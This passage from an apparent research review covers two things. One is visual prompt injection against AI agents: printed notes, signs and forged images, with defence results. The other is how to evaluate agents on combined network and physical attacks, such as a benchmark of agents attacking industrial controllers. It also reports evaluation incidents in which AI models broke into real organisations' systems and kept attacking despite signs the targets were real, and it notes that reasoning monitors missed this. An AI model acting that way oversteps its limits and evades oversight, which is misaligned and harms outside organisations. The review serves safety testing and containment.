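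Larger type and a sharper image each raised the replacement command's success rate on that Qwen model by more than 25 percentage points. Letting the attacker try several versions of a command largely removed the advantage of images in two of the three models tested this way. A test that makes only one attempt, in small print, can therefore make a model look much safer than it is. Legibility is only part of the explanation, because Liu and colleagues found that models could often transcribe a command that they hadn't obeyed.

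These results suggest that testing a model with planted text usually gives a cautious estimate of how well it resists the same words in an image of a page. They don't establish this for signs in a room, where distance, angle and surroundings also matter, or for forged photographs, which have no text equivalent. Visual attacks still matter even if each attempt is less likely to succeed, because a passer-by may be able to put up a sign but have no access to the agent's files.

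### Defences and their costs

The table summarises the defences that these studies tested against misleading images and signs. Changes in attack success compare results before and after each defence was applied.

| Defence | Attack | Change in attack success | Cost to normal work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore writing in the scene | Printed notes | GPT-4o: 27.0% to 6.7%; Gemini: 29.4% to 0.3% | None found in sorting |
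| Second check of the plan by the same model | Printed notes | GPT-4o: 27.0% to 4.1%; Gemini: 29.4% to 2.9% | None found in sorting |
| Covering all writing in the image | Printed notes | To 0% for all three models | None found in sorting |
| Separate agents for perceiving and deciding | Misleading signs | To about 3% | Over 95% of helpful signs still worked |
| Five safety rules in the prompt | Forged evidence | GPT-5.6 Sol: 34.5% to 12.3%; MiniMax-M3: 14.3% to 12.2% | Not measured |
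| Cleaning the text and image before the model sees them | Instructions in an additional image (RedPhys) | 49.1% to 50.8% | Not measured |

The sorting task never required the robot to read anything, so the experiment could not reveal the main drawback of covering all the writing, which otherwise looks like a perfect defence. Samarakoon and colleagues acknowledge that the defences could hurt work that depends on labels, such as handling medicines. Chang and colleagues included useful signs in their tests and found that six existing defences severely reduced the agents' usefulness. Their own design, the fourth in the table, did much better, though an independent test would be stronger evidence.

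Multimodal-SEA doesn't show how its safety rules affect legitimate requests, because the researchers gave those requests only to models without the rules. This is a serious omission, since GPT-5.6 Sol completed so few of them even without the rules. With the rules, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to call out 71.7% of the forged items, compared with 61.7% without them. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the rules prevent harmful actions without improving recognition. But the measure also counts a miss when the agent never opens an item, or when it refuses to pay an invoice without calling it a forgery. A more cautious agent could therefore score worse without being any worse at spotting forgeries.

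In RedPhys, the cleaning defence cut the success rate of attack instructions in the text prompt from 65.6% to 43.9%, but it had no effect on instructions in an image. A developer who tested it only on text would have good reason to deploy it, without knowing that attacks through images still worked.

Models are less likely to follow malicious instructions in images than in text, so Zhang and colleagues propose converting all untrusted text into images before the model reads it. This reduced performance only slightly on customer-service tasks, but it lowered the completion rates of two of the three models on software-repair tasks by 9 to 10 percentage points. It also does not protect against attacks that arrive as images.

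In their tests, the picture defence cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks on documents from 75% to zero for GPT-5.4 mini. When attackers could adapt to the defence, they succeeded in up to 17.8% of cases. The zeros in the table come from testing defences against only the original 20 printed notes, so a determined attacker might get past those defences more often than the experiment suggests.

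## Testing attacks that combine digital and physical steps

An attack on equipment inside a building might require an agent to break into the company's network, find the right room on a floor plan and steer a robot to it. Researchers have tested all these abilities, but on separate tasks. Whether the separate scores predict success at the whole attack depends on how the stages affect one another and whether the agent can repeat or avoid a stage it is bad at.

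### Multiplying stage scores

Suppose an attack has four stages. An agent has a 90% chance of success at three of them and a 5% chance at the fourth, which requires it to read a floor plan. If the stages are independent and the agent gets one try at each, its chance of completing the attack is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05, or 3.6%. If a newer model reads floor plans well enough to have a 90% chance at the fourth stage, and nothing else changes, the overall chance rises to 66%.

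One reason Anthropic gives for splitting Drone-Bench into sub-tasks is that steady progress on each part gives warning of what would otherwise look like a sudden jump in the results for whole attacks. The hacking scores alone would show no change.

Multiplying the success rates for each stage can give the wrong overall rate, even if each stage's rate is accurate. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that an average pass rate doesn't reveal how the chance of success varies between tasks. Suppose an agent averages 60% success at hacking and 60% at reading plans across two equally common types of building. If it always succeeds at both in one type and succeeds at each 20% of the time in the other, it completes both stages in 52% of buildings. If in one type it always succeeds at hacking but succeeds at reading plans 20% of the time, and in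 the other type the rates are reversed, it completes both stages in 20% of buildings. Multiplying the averages gives 36% in both cases.

### A chain measured on real controllers

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) recorded how far agents got at each stage of an attack on industrial equipment. It used four commercial controllers and four simulated processes, such as a heater and a set of linked tanks. Five models attempted each pairing of controller and process three times, for a total of 240 runs. The agent started with network access to a controller, a description of the process and a harmful goal, but it didn't know which protocol the controller used or which stored values mattered. It could take up to 100 actions and saw only text and numbers.

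| Stage | Runs that completed it | Share of runs that completed the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Find the controller's service | 191 | 79.6% of all 240 |
| Read valid data from it | 142 | 74.3% |
| Change a stored value | 141 | 99.3% |
| Change a value that the process uses | 137 | 97.2% |
| Disturb the process briefly | 115 | 83.9% |
| Hold the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 | 65.2% |

The percentages multiply to the overall success rate of 31.3%. This would be true of any data, because each percentage is calculated only from the runs that completed the previous stage, so it is not evidence that scores from separate tests can be multiplied.

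In a second, more informative experiment, Zhou and colleagues replaced the four controllers with a software controller that used one common protocol. All 60 runs then changed a value that the process used. In the main experiment, 75 of the 137 runs that got this far succeeded. Multiplying that rate by 60 predicts about 33 successes, and 30 runs succeeded.

The small difference may come from which models got through the early stages. GPT-5.5, by far the best model, accounted for 40 of the 137 runs but only 12 of the 60. Applying its success rate to its 12 runs and the other models' combined rate to the remaining 48 predicts 29.7 successes, almost exactly the observed number. Multiplication worked well here, but both experiments used the same models, processes and harness. Nobody has shown that it works when the hacking score comes from one benchmark and the vision score from another.

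*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a similar success, using a random sample of steps to estimate a system's success rate per step before a very long run. The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Its steps are all alike, and the correct position before each one is known. An intrusion has neither property, because its steps vary, from reading a plan to finding a password, and the starting point of each stage depends on what the agent did earlier.

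Tests of single stages usually start from a state that the testers have prepared. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, a theoretical paper on combining such tests, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) use the term "transport assumption" for the assumption that an agent will do no better from the states it reaches by itself than from prepared ones. They stress that testing the stages can't confirm this. An agent can also do worse from the states it reaches by itself, as Claude Fable 5 did when it had to fly a real drone using its own map instead of a prepared one.

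### Dependence, retries and alternative routes

The stages of a task can succeed or fail together. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which a hidden factor decides both stages. If the factor is favourable with probability r, the agent completes the task with probability r, but multiplying the two stage scores gives r². A model that refuses the whole task in half its runs and otherwise always succeeds would score 50% on each stage and 50% on the task, while multiplication predicts 25%.

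If an agent gets one try at each stage and can't bypass any of them, its chance of completing the attack is at most its chance of completing its weakest stage, and at least 1 minus the sum of the stages' failure rates. This holds however the stages depend on one another. With four stages at 90% each, the chance of completing the attack is between 60% and 90%, depending on how the stages are related. If the perception stage is at 5% instead, the range is 0 to 5%. Dependence between stages therefore matters much more once a very weak stage has improved.

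An agent that usually misreads the plan can still succeed by retrying, but it would need to know which reading was right. If each reading had an independent 5% chance of being right, 45 readings would give a 90% chance that at least one was. In practice, the readings probably wouldn't be independent.

How much a retry helps an agent also depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. Suppose testers start an agent ten times at each of four stages and it fails all 40 times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many more attempts, each a single try at one stage, the agent could make while testers could still claim with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the claim holds for at least 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the claim holds for only 10, so the same 40 failures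 provide much less assurance.

Attackers often keep their progress when a digital stage fails, because a stolen password usually still works after the next step fails. Failures in physical stages are harder to recover from. A crashed drone may be impossible to retrieve, and a guard who has seen it may call the police, which ends the attack instead of restarting it. Attacks that combine both types of stage fall between these two cases, so testers have to specify the consequences of each failure.

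An agent may also be able to avoid reading the floor plan, because some buildings may have a text file that lists the same doors. The calculations in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* assume that the agent can't skip a stage in this way. Suppose 30% of buildings have such a file and the agent uses it correctly 90% of the time, but it has to read the plan in the other buildings. Its average success rate at this stage rises from 5% to 30.5%, and its chance of completing the attack from 3.6% to 22%. A test that forces the agent to use the floor plan measures its vision accurately but could greatly understate the average risk across buildings.

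### What published tests combine

No public benchmark appears to combine network intrusion with photographs, building plans or drone video in one task. The closest test is Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which bases its attack scenarios on real incidents. In some scenarios, the model has to find login details in simulated recordings of meetings. The scenarios also include simulated employees, some easier to deceive than others. This goes well beyond the usual command-line test, but speech-to-text software processes the recordings, so the model may receive only transcripts. The benchmark is private, and Irregular's description, a working draft, gives no scores.

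Irregular tests single skills, sequences of steps and whole campaigns, because models often do well on individual tasks but fail to combine them. It concludes that single-task tests "underestimate operational risk", but in the case it describes they seem more likely to overestimate it, since a model that can't combine its skills is less dangerous than its separate scores suggest. Single-task tests would underestimate the risk if the model could recover from errors or find another route, which a campaign test would also reveal.

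Two other benchmarks combine networks and machines, but neither tests an agent as the attacker. In *α³-SecBench* (2026), agents control drones during attacks on everything from sensors to communications. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), teams of language models defend a perimeter while an attacker falsifies an intruder's reported position. The models receive reference images instead of camera views.

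The table shows which combinations of input and action published tests cover, with examples.

| Input | Answer a question or do office work | Break into a computer | Command industrial equipment | Move a robot or drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and numbers | PhysAI-Bench | Cybench, Zero Energy | Cooling Tower, PLCBench | α³-Bench, through dialogue |
| Screenshots | OSWorld 2.0 | HackWorld | Not established (Booz Allen) | None found |
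| Sound recordings | MultiMedia-TerminalBench | CyScenarioBench (private) | None found | None found |
| Photographs and plans | AgentVista, AEC-Bench | None found | None found | None found |
| Live camera view | MissionBench | None found | None found | DroneCATS, Embody |

Filling every cell would still leave a gap, because an attack can require several cells in one run.

Existing tests also rarely check whether an agent can predict or confirm the effects of its actions. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 64 benchmarks ranging from computer use to robotics. Most explicitly score how well the agent acts, but only 5 score whether it predicts an action's effect and only 3 whether it confirms the result. In the other benchmarks, these abilities affect the score only through success or failure at the whole task. In a combined attack, an agent that wrongly believes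 it has unlocked a door will send a robot to a door that is still locked, and a single final score would not show why the attack failed.

### Four ways to run the test

The cheapest design gives the agent each task in two forms, once with a picture and once with text that ordinary conversion tools have extracted from it. Suppose there are 100 such pairs, and the agent solves 25 tasks only with the image and 5 only with the text. In the other 70 pairs it succeeds or fails both times, so they don't affect the difference, which is (25 − 5)/100, or 20 percentage points. The standard error is

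√(25 + 5 − (25 − 5)²/100) / 100 = √26 / 100 ≈ 5.1 percentage points

and the 95% interval is 20 ± 1.96 × 5.1, or about 10 to 30 points. If the two forms were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur about once in 3,000 tries.

With only 20 pairs and the same proportions (5 tasks solved only with images and 1 only with text), the interval would run from about −2 to 42 points, and the testers couldn't rule out that images made no difference. Keeping the results paired also narrows the interval. If the agent solved another 30 of the 100 tasks in both forms, comparing only the totals (55 against 35) would widen it to about 6 to 34 points.

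The result depends on who or what turns the picture into text, because a person who describes the picture does the perceiving for the agent. Testers could include both a person's description and the converted text to separate how much seeing the picture helps from how good the conversion is. Even then, the test covers only one stage of an attack, and testers give the agent the relevant picture.

Testers can measure how much poor perception lowers the success rate of a whole attack by giving the agent correct information at one stage. They run the attack with the floor plan, then with a correct list of its rooms and doors instead. In the four-stage example, this would raise the success rate from 3.6% to 73%. Ten runs of each version would usually be enough to detect this difference, since the agent would succeed about seven times with the list and probably not at all without it. If the agent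 also failed with the list, better vision alone would not help it much.

PLCBench includes a milder version of this experiment, in which Zhou and colleagues gave the agents more readings from inside the process. Across 90 matched runs, successes rose from 38 to 57, although the agents were about as good at reaching the controller as before. The extra readings were numbers rather than images or video, but the result suggests that better information about the physical process can matter even when the hacking stays the same.

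Supplying the answer also tells the agent that the building's layout matters, so the agent no longer has to realise this and look for the plan. The resulting gain therefore reflects both better reading and the hint. Testers who want to measure only the effect of better reading should point out the plan in both versions.

A full simulated run requires the agent to find a plan, and it includes dependence between stages, retries and alternative routes. Such a simulation takes a lot of work to build. Zero Energy took five months, even without a building, cameras or robots. A full run can also produce a floor effect, where agents fail so often that their scores are hard to tell apart. An agent with a 3.6% chance of success would need about 81 runs to have a 95% chance of succeeding once. Hidden markers for each stage, like those in PLCBench, would show how far each failed run got. The simulated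 clock should also keep running while the model thinks, so that slow replies count against it.

Only a supervised physical run can show whether the agent can handle real cameras, radio delays and doors that differ slightly from the plan. Each run requires staff, equipment and time to reset, which limits the number of runs. Five successes in five runs would still be compatible with a true success rate of 55%. Physical runs are therefore better for checking whether a simulation is realistic than for estimating a success rate. If staff approve each movement, as they did in Booz Allen's laboratory, the result measures the agent and its supervisors together.

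Testers can combine real and simulated parts of a plant. PLCBench connected real controllers to simulated tanks and heaters, and its 240 runs took 118 hours of controller time, or about half an hour each. A test of an attack with digital and physical steps could similarly use a real network and recorded drone video with a simulated robot, though the video wouldn't change when the robot moved.

The paired tasks and the supplied perception are a sensible place to start. If an agent rarely completes the attack even with a perfect description of the building, it will probably do no better with the picture, and an expensive physical run would add little. An agent that often succeeds with the description is a much better candidate for the full test.

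### Is the digital step the decisive one?

If breaking in is the hard part of an attack, a hacking score already captures most of the risk and a combined test adds little. Results on PLCBench support this for GPT-5.5, but less so for the other four models. GPT-5.5 failed in 10 of its 48 runs, and in 8 of those it never changed a value that the process used. Once it had changed one, it almost always achieved the physical goal. The other four models had more trouble after this point, failing there in 60 of their 97 runs.

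The objection is therefore fairly strong for equipment that an agent can control through numbers alone, at least for the best models. It is weaker for attacks that depend on a particular place. In the four-stage example, raising the hacking stage from 0.9 to 1.0 while perception stays at 0.05 increases the overall chance of success only from 3.6% to 4.1%. The agent's weakest step limits that chance the most, and hacking is becoming less likely to be that step as models complete ranges like Zero Energy in every run.

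Physical steps need people and hardware. An attacker can try thousands of passwords from another country, but a drone has to take off near the target building, and someone has to buy it and may have to collect it. These requirements limit the number of attempts and increase the chance of getting caught, so a modest success rate at a physical step is less alarming than the same rate at a step the agent can easily repeat.

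But Anthropic points out that drones are readily available and that hobbyists use them. A person can also take the place of the robot, with the agent studying photographs and telling the person where to go. Irregular wants its benchmark to show whether a model can guide someone with little skill through an attack on a network. In a physical version, volunteers could try to find a dummy target in a building that the testers control, with and without the agent's help. The difference in their results would show how much the agent helps.

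### Keeping the test contained

Tests of this kind could also cause real harm, as ordinary cyber evaluations already have. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the environment provided by Irregular had left the connection open.

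Four of the six runs involved a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the simulated target, so it attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached had noticed the intrusion.

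In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It also revised its July explanation, which had attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty set-up and to the models' belief that everything they saw was simulated. It now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

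An isolated network would have prevented these four incidents, but testers sometimes allow internet access on purpose. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* describes one such AISI evaluation. The agents tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and to persuade its maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI reported no real-world harm from the incident and said it was introducing monitoring that could block such actions during a run.

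Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out precautions for outside evaluators who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards. They should verify before every evaluation that the test environment is sealed, and have the model look for ways out under close supervision. They should also confirm that each task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task often look for a solution outside it. Prompts should state the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of making claims that may be false. A monitor should watch the run and end it if the agent exceeds those limits. Anthropic has resumed external cyber evaluations on these terms.

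In a combined test, a photograph of a real building could cause the same confusion as the shared company name, since current models can often work out where a picture was taken. Testers should therefore use buildings they own or have invented. They also have to plan what a physical device will do when a monitor blocks its commands. Blocking a shell command leaves the computer unchanged, but a drone that stops receiving commands in mid-air still needs a way to land.

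The safeguards around a moving machine shouldn't depend on the model's reasoning or output. Anthropic found that monitors designed to read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. A net around the flying area, a speed limit built into the motor and an emergency switch held by a supervisor would work even if the model and the monitor were both wrong. Only the supervised physical run needs these safeguards, because the other three designs can use recorded pictures and simulated machines on an isolated network.
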